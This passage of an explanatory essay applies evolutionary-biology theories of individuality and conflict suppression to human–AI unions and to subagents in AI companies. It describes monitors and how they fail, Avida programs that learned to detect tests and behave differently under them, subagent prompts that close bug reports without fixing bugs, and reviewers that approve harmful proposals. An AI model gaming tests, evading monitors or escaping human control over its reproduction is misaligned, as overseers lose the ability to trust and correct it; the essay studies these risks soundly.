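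Rainey suggests that inheriting an AI from only one parent would probably work best, as it does with mitochondria.

### Three routes to a joint individual

In 2026, Rainey placed this proposal in a wider class he called autogenic transitions, in which a lineage produces something new from within itself that then becomes part of how the lineage reproduces. The smooth cells in *Pseudomonas* mats are a partial precedent, since they begin as cheats and later found the next mats. Transmissible cancers also arise within a lineage, but they separate from it and remain harmful.

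Rainey describes three routes by which people and AI might form an individual.

| Route | How the AI persists | Does the pair reproduce? |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI | Developers update and retrain it | No |
| AI lineages | It makes copies of itself, which vary | Yes, if people and AI lineages become reliably joined |
| Inherited AI | Parents pass it to their children | Yes |

Today's language models fit the first route best. They change from version to version and affect how people live, but they do not produce new human–AI pairs. In 2025, Rainey and Michael Hochberg described this kind of AI as a system spread across the world, "nonreplicating, yet unified in function", that would influence which people and groups do well (quoted in Bownds, 2025, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*). Rainey considers the borderline case of a society that lets people have children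 only if they use a particular AI. Selection would then favour people who do well with that AI, but the pair would still have no offspring of its own.

The third route is the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition because the AI is part of human inheritance from the start. All three routes remain hypothetical. Rainey's paper describes how one could recognize such a transition and does not predict that it will happen, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026).

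Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, responds to Rainey and Hochberg by separating whether two partners reproduce as a unit from whether they think as one, since either can happen without the other. Shi sorts human–AI relations into five levels. At the lowest, a person uses AI as a tool and could drop it without changing any mental habits. At the highest level, which nobody has shown to exist, the person and the AI jointly keep and revise memories of events. Someone may depend heavily on a navigation app even though it remains an outside aid, so growing reliance on AI is weak evidence that people and AI form either a reproductive or a cognitive individual.

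### AI lineages that depend on people

Most of the published dispute concerns the second route, AI that copies itself. Eörs Szathmáry, who co-wrote the 1995 book on major transitions, warned about such AI in April 2026 with Viktor Müller and Luc Steels. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from the environment. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that the three want people to keep complete control over AI reproduction.

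The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the warning exaggerates the danger. But *The Selfish Machine*, which he wrote with Simon Friederich, accepts that AI would be a grave danger if it reproduced without human supervision. The main disagreement is over how likely that is to happen.

Breeders can also lose control. In a magazine essay, Rainey (2023) recalls an experiment with Avida in which Charles Ofria tried to remove programs that copied themselves faster than their parents. Ofria measured each mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. Soon mutants evolved that detected the test environment and stopped copying themselves until the test ended.

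In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model when selection would favour AI that helps people. Helping slows an AI lineage's copying, and if all lineages share the benefits of a thriving human population, the helpful ones gain no advantage over the rest. They can gain one if the AI sometimes fails, because people may choose to restore the lineages that helped them. A single fault can stop many instances of one model at once because they share weights and equipment.

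In a simple version with invented numbers, helpful instances double in a normal year and the others triple. In one year out of ten, a fault destroys 90 per cent of the others, but people restore all the helpful ones.

| Share of instances that help people | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|
| None | 2.14-fold |
| 20% | 2.22-fold |
| All | 1.87-fold |

Here, a lineage grows fastest when 20 per cent of its instances help people. Helping would not speed its growth if people restored both kinds equally, or if at least a quarter of the other instances could survive a fault without people.

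Lo and Zhao find that selection can erode this arrangement, because AI lineages gain by learning to restore themselves and people gain by leaving others to find and restore helpful AI. Even if selection keeps some AI helpful, people may still die out. But in their model, AI that cannot restore itself at all weakens as the human population shrinks, which prevents it from driving people to extinction. Mutual dependence can therefore protect people without turning the partners into one individual.

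### Which partner ends up in charge

If people and AI became one individual, they might not control it equally. In the union that produced complex cells, the host was an archaeon, a single-celled organism. It gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the cell's genes, while the bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost most of its own. Rainey warns that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Having created AI would not protect them, because selection would depend on how well the whole reproduced, whichever part was in control.

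The history of the cell supports only part of this warning. It shows that partners can become very unequal, but not that the one that began the union lost control. Rainey leaves open whether the archaeon engulfed the bacterium or the bacterium invaded the archaeon. If the archaeon engulfed the bacterium, it both began the union and ended up in control.

Unlike mitochondria, people would also be responsible for reproduction. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes the future that Rainey and Hochberg imagine, in which people provide reproduction and energy while AI handles information. An AI that passes only from parents to children cannot spread unless people have children. That gives people some power, though less if AI influences who has children and with whom. The institute reports that AI systems already affect people's choice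 of partner.

Hochberg is less worried than Rainey, and notes that the parts lost their autonomy in many past transitions, but that these transitions produced more complex and stable forms of life. However, that stability belongs to the whole. A honeybee colony, for example, can thrive while almost none of its workers reproduce. In the businesses Rainey imagines, people could lose control without any change in how humans reproduce, because a company could replace employees who did not follow the AI's routines.

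## Which ways of suppressing conflict carry over to AI organizations

A company can replace an employee who ignores its AI's routines, and it can replace an AI subagent even more easily. Bodies and insect colonies also control their members, but their safeguards evolved because cells and insects could reproduce in ways that harmed the whole. Whether these safeguards have useful counterparts among AI agents depends on how closely a subagent resembles a cell or a worker bee.

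### The cases side by side

| Parts | Whole | What a part can gain | What holds it back | How this fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | Genome | A place in more than half of the offspring | Fair meiosis, suppressor genes | A new driver spreads before a suppressor arises |
| Mitochondria | Cell | More copies than normal mitochondria | Inheritance from one parent, selection among cells | Small populations weaken selection among cells |
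| Cells | Animal body | Faster division than other cells | One-cell start, germ line, cell death, immune attack | Tumours, a few of which spread to new hosts |
| Amoebae | Fruiting body | A place among the spores, not in the stalk | Close relatedness | Unrelated strains mix |
| Workers | Honeybee colony | Sons of their own | Policing | Police do not recognize some eggs |
| Hens | Cage | More eggs than cage-mates, and so selection for breeding | Choice of whole cages | The breeder scores each hen alone |
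| Models playing group games | Group of players | More imitators | Many small groups | Everyone plays in one group |
| Subagents | Company | A higher score on their own task | Tests, permissions, reviewers | Tests miss the harm, reviewers share the weakness |

In every row except the last, a successful part leaves more copies or offspring. A successful subagent gets only a high score, which leads to more copies of the subagent if somebody uses the score to decide what to run next time.

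### Cooperation and conflict as separate scales

David Queller and Joan Strassmann proposed in *Beyond society* (2009) that an organism is any group whose parts cooperate a great deal and conflict very little. They use separate scales for cooperation and conflict because the opposite of high cooperation is an absence of cooperation, not conflict, as Strassmann explains in *What is the meaning of 'one'?* (2009). The two scales produce four kinds of group, shown here with examples from *What is an organism?*, a set of conference slides by Queller and Strassmann.

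| | Less conflict | More conflict |
|---|---|---|
| More cooperation | Organisms: a whale, a honeybee colony, a host cell with its mitochondria | Societies: a human city, a legume with its nitrogen-fixing bacteria |
| Less cooperation | Simple groups: a clone of aphids, a buffalo and its cattle egrets | Competitors: a lion and a gazelle |

Queller and Strassmann classify a group by its actual rather than potential conflict. Honeybee workers have much potential conflict over who produces males, but policing keeps nearly all of it from affecting the colony. The definition doesn't require an organism's parts to touch, share genes or belong to one species, so it would not exclude a group of AI agents just because they are separate programs. The parts also don't have to depend on each other completely. Social aphids count as organisms under this definition, although they fail West and colleagues'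 dependence test for a major transition.

Both societies and simple groups can become organisms. The ancestors of honeybees formed societies that already cooperated but had to reduce conflict, while the ancestors of *Volvox* formed simple groups that had little conflict but had to cooperate more. Many AI teams start out as simple groups. For example, subagents that search separate folders neither harm nor help each other. The team that recommended false news articles mainly needed more cooperation, because its members did not combine what they knew. The consulting teams were closer to societies, since some agents tried to stop a proposal that others were trying to finish.

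These placements are based on conflict between goals, whereas biologists look at conflict that selection has produced. They are also rough, because the scales have no units. *Contextual organismality* also objects that placing a group at a single point on such a chart treats it as if it never changed. That matters even more for AI agents, because new instructions can move the same team to a different corner between jobs.

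### Does the biological precedent apply to subagents?

Parts that multiply inside a whole tend to evolve ways of exploiting it unless something stops them. This precedent gives reason to expect the same of subagents in an AI organization only if they meet Lewontin's three conditions for selection and the traits that lead to more copies harm the organization. Otherwise, selection may have nothing to act on, or it may favour traits that help the organization.

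Clarke's account of transitions is meant to apply at any level and to any material. In what Clarke calls a State One population, individuals have heritable differences in fitness, and all selection is among individuals. In a State Two population, the members of a group no longer have such differences, so all selection is among groups. A transition starts when something ties the fitness of group members together, so that some of the heritable variation lies between groups. A mutation that makes cells sticky could do this, because cells that stay together share surroundings. Clarke specifies that the individuals are alive, but the argument relies only on heritable differences in fitness.

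Identical subagents that a company discards after each job are in neither state. They leave no descendants, so selection cannot favour cheats among them. In this respect they resemble the members of a State Two group, but they never competed as independent reproducers, and the company may not reproduce either. The same model may act differently from one run to the next because its output is partly random, but those differences disappear when the job ends.

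The conditions can hold for things that outlast a job, such as prompts, memories and the choice of model. Suppose a company has a library of prompts for subagents that fix software bugs. With 90 per cent of the prompts, a subagent closes 10 bug reports a day and fixes all 10 bugs. With the other 10 per cent, it takes a shortcut and closes 12 reports a day but fixes only 6 of the bugs. The table compares a company that never changes its library with one that copies prompts each week in proportion to how many reports subagents close with them.

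| | Start | After 13 weeks | After 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut prompts, library unchanged | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Bugs fixed per subagent per day | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Shortcut prompts, copied by reports closed | 10% | 54% | 93% |
| Bugs fixed per subagent per day | 9.6 | 7.8 | 6.3 |

The company that never copies a prompt still loses 0.4 fixes per subagent per day, because some of its subagents are trying to close reports while it wants bugs fixed. Goal conflict can therefore arise without selection, whenever someone writes instructions that differ from what the organization wants. Selection affects whether the conflict spreads, and can also remove it. If the company copied prompts in proportion to the bugs they fixed, the shortcut prompts would fall below 1 per cent within five weeks.

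Researchers have already produced this kind of spread, for example in the market that charged agents for every token.

Reinforcement learning can give every copy of a model a habit that scores well but harms the organization. This is not selection among subagents, because all the copies will share the changed weights and none gains at another's expense.

Okasha warns that biologists have sometimes applied theories of cheating too widely. For example, Rainey and colleagues objected in 2014 to calling every substance that a microbe releases a "public good" without checking whether making it lowers the microbe's fitness or whether it helps other cells. Likewise, an AI subagent that does poor work is a cheat in the biological sense only if it gained something from the poor work and that gain affected what the company ran next.

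Clarke points out that research on what keeps groups stable tends to assume that there is always a way to cheat and that some mutation will find it. In some groups there may be no way to cheat. Companies might be able to design some jobs so that cheating is impossible.

A biological safeguard could be useful against goal conflict even where the precedent fails. In Clarke's account, complex safeguards such as policing evolve late, through selection among groups that a simpler mechanism has already formed, but a company can install them on its first day. However, natural selection also maintains a body's defences, because animals with weak ones leave fewer offspring, while a company's safeguards last only as long as somebody keeps paying for them.

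### Shared weights as relatedness

Sharing weights makes copies of a model likely to respond in the same way to the same input, but it does not give them a common interest. Cells in a clone have a common interest because helping a neighbour passes on the genes they share. A subagent that helps another copy does not thereby spread their shared weights, and training did not favour those weights for their ability to spread.

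Copies of a model can have conflicting aims because a prompt can set the aim itself. For example, one agent may have to finish a feature while another has to block unsafe code. Liver cells and skin cells also receive different signals, but their responses evolved to benefit the same genes.

*Design for an Individual* argues that relatedness does not fully explain biological transitions either, because some united unrelated partners. Even where relatedness is high, it explains why the parts cooperate but not how the group came to consist of relatives.

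Genetically identical cells can also behave differently. *Community First Theory* reports that cells in a clone of the single-celled organism *Tetrahymena* settled into different states, some coupled to other cells and some not. It calls this "conflicts of informational interest", but it is not conflict in Bourke's sense, because the cells are clones.

Agents with the same weights may also miss the same mistakes, a risk unrelated to conflict. Suppose a coding agent makes a certain mistake in 10 per cent of jobs, and a reviewer misses that mistake one time in five. If the reviewer's lapses are unrelated to the agent's, 2 per cent of jobs end with an undetected mistake. If the reviewer is a copy that misses whatever the first agent missed, the figure is 10 per cent. Anthropic's AI shopkeeper and its manager had this kind of problem.

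Using a model from another developer may reduce shared mistakes, but it makes the organization more like a union of unrelated partners, which can go wrong. *Problems of multi-species organisms* (Queller and Strassmann, 2016) gives the example of *Cymothoa exigua*, a marine crustacean that destroys a fish's tongue and takes its place. The fish can still feed, but crustaceans of this kind can stunt their hosts' growth and damage their tissue. The crustacean can gain from harming its host because the two animals reproduce separately and their partnership may end before the fish dies.

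A part can therefore do a useful job for the whole without sharing the whole's interests. For instance, an outside developer that charges by the token earns more if its agent writes more than the job requires, even if the agent itself has no interest in doing so.

### Fresh starts and a protected original

A company that starts every subagent from one stored version imitates a bottleneck. Any odd instructions or false information that built up during the last job disappear, and the new subagents all start the same. This works only if the restart resets everything that affects behaviour. Shared files and notes from earlier sessions can carry a problem into the next job even if the weights and the prompt are unchanged.

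A restart also cannot remove a fault in the stored version, because every new subagent inherits it. Selection among an animal's offspring can remove a harmful mutation, but a company with only one stored version has no healthy alternatives to select. To get the same protection, the company would have to keep several versions and compare how well whole teams do with each.

The closest match to a biological safeguard may be a rule that subagents cannot change or copy the stored weights and standard prompts. Under this rule, the weights and prompts resemble a germ line, and the running subagents body cells, whose mutations die with the body. A subagent that finds a harmful shortcut therefore cannot pass it on to later subagents.

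This separation is easy to break by accident. If a company trains its next model on records of what subagents did, the subagents' habits can get into the new model's weights. Subagents can also pass on differences without changing the weights, by writing notes that later subagents read or by starting further subagents and writing their instructions. Some cell lines in fused colonies of sea squirts benefit from a similarly incomplete separation. Protecting the original weights also doesn't stop a subagent from doing immediate harm, such as deleting a database, just as having a separate germ line doesn't prevent tumours.

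### Monitors as police

Policing leaves honeybee workers little to gain from laying eggs, so few have evolved to try. A monitoring agent can block a harmful action, but that alone does not make the next attempt less likely. If a shortcut succeeds only once in 50 tries, a subagent with no memory of the 49 failures may try it in every job. Attempts become rarer only if someone uses the monitor's findings to change the prompt, the task or the training.

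Deleting the prompts that a monitor catches can make the remaining harm harder to detect. Suppose a library contains equal numbers of prompts with obvious harmful shortcuts and prompts with subtle ones. If the monitor catches 90 per cent of the obvious kind and 10 per cent of the subtle kind, and the company deletes them, nine subtle shortcuts remain for every obvious one after one round. The Avida programs that stopped copying themselves during a test evolved through a similar process.

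Honeybee workers and AI monitors also police for different reasons. A worker helps spread more copies of her own genes when she removes another worker's egg, so selection maintains the behaviour. A monitor has no such stake in the result and polices only because of its training and instructions. If its instructions favour quick approvals, it may approve too much.

Honeybees and immune cells can look for a chemical marker, but a subagent's harmful plan may have no comparable marker. The monitor then has to understand the work well enough to judge it.

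### Withholding information and permissions

Honeybee workers cannot tell which of their sisters are full sisters, so they do not favour them. Queller and Strassmann list a "veil of ignorance" and fair meiosis among the things that control conflict between two versions of the same gene. A company can use ignorance too, for example by hiding who wrote a piece of code so that a reviewing agent cannot favour its own team.

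Withholding information prevents only conflicts that depend on that information. A subagent told to close as many reports as possible can take shortcuts without knowing anyone's identity. A language model might also work out the author from comments or writing style, whereas the bees have stayed ignorant because nothing in the colony gives them a reliable cue.

Ignorance can have a drawback for an organization that it does not have for the bees. An agent that knows only its own subtask is less able to notice that the whole project will do harm, as the consulting teams showed. A company therefore has to withhold information an agent could misuse while still giving it what it needs to recognize a problem.

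Restricting permissions avoids some of this difficulty, because an agent can then see the whole project without being able to change it. A loose biological parallel appears in *The social organism*, where Strassmann and Queller extend Leigh's comparison of the genome to a parliament. Their slides list dividing power among "committees" as one way to resolve conflict. Similarly, a company might let one agent write code but require another to release it. This fails if the second agent approves whatever it receives, as happened when a coding agent proposed to maximize false articles.

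### Scoring whole teams

Muir's hens became easier to house together when he selected whole cages for breeding. A company can likewise judge subagents by the whole team's result. In Clarke's terms, this aligns the members' fates, since one member can no longer do well while the others do badly.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Evolutionary biology offers new perspectives on designing AI* reports the computer scientist Kate Larson's distinction between a coalition, in which agents work together towards a goal, and a team, in which they also act for the group when this reduces their own success. A subagent has success of its own, separate from the team's, only if someone scores or rewards it separately. A developer can therefore remove one source of conflict by not scoring or rewarding subagents separately. Breeders of hens do not have this option, because each hen still eats, fights and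 lays eggs of her own.

But a shared score works as group selection only if there are several teams to compare and the company keeps what made the best one succeed. In the games where all the agents sat at one table, there was no other team to select. If the company forms new teams at random from members of the old ones, it may break up a good combination. Scoring a large team as a whole also makes it hard to tell which members helped. If one subagent out of 50 does nothing, the score may hardly change.

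A team can also raise its score without doing what the developer wanted. Malenfant found that agents learned a shortcut instead of warning each other. Team scoring aligns the members with the score, but someone still has to check that the score matches what the organization needs.

### Measures that find individuals but not conflict

It would be convenient to measure how far a group of agents has become one individual and to read the amount of conflict from the result. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, offer a measure that needs neither genes nor offspring. They treat an individual as a set of parts whose present state carries information about its own future. If *S* is the state of the system now and *S*′ its next state, one version of the measure is

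*I*(*S*′; *S*) = *H*(*S*′) − *H*(*S*′ | *S*)

where *H*(*S*′) is the uncertainty about the next state, in bits, and *H*(*S*′ | *S*) is the uncertainty that remains once the present state is known. Another version first subtracts whatever the environment alone would predict. Individuality then comes in degrees, and one individual can be nested inside another, as cells are in a body. In principle, the method could pick out a subagent, a team and a company as individuals at three levels.

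But a group in conflict can score as high as a group in agreement. Suppose two companies each have a pair of agents in charge of a safety filter, which is equally likely to start on or off. In one company, the agents agree to leave the filter as it is. In the other, one agent turns it on whenever it is off, and the other turns it off whenever it is on, so it changes every hour.

| | Uncertainty about the next state | Uncertainty once the present state is known | Measure |
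|---|---|---|---|
| Agents leave the filter alone | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Agents reverse each other every hour | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

Both systems predict their own future perfectly, so both get the highest possible score. Irregular conflict would lower the score, but so would ordinary faults. The first company's score would fall to 0.53 bits if its filter switched by accident in 10 per cent of hours, and so would the second's if its agents failed to reverse each other in 10 per cent of hours.

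The measure also has difficulty finding boundaries. According to *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide *n* variables into a system and its environment. Ten subagents with one variable each already give 1,022. Krakauer and colleagues show that their two measures of individuality never decrease when the system takes in more of its surroundings, so finding an exact boundary would require some penalty for size. They also leave aside how selection might benefit one level or another, and so do not claim to detect conflict.

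Copies of the same model pose a different problem, because two subagents may have exactly the same contents. In *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) distinguishes identical copies by changing one and checking whether the change reaches the other. The paper applies this test to cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by a fixed rule, and proves that under one rule a square pattern with sides of *q* cells becomes four separate individuals by step *q*. A similar test could show whether two AI agents are working independently, but not whether they are working together or against each other, because changing one agent's plan affects the other in both cases.

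To find conflict, an observer also needs to know each agent's goals, or the outcomes its score rewards, and whether these can all be achieved at once.

### Unity inside, harm outside

Even when a group has no internal conflict, we can't infer that it treats others well. Queller and Strassmann's examples of organisms made from two species include certain parasitic wasps and the viruses they carry. The virus passes from a wasp to her offspring, and conflict between wasp and virus is under control. The virus helps the wasp by attacking the caterpillar in which her young develop.

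An AI organization could be just as united and do just as much harm to its customers or the public. Removing internal conflict could even increase that harm. In the consulting teams, the agents that clashed with the rest were those that objected to harmful proposals. Without them, the teams would have had less conflict, but nobody would have objected to those proposals.
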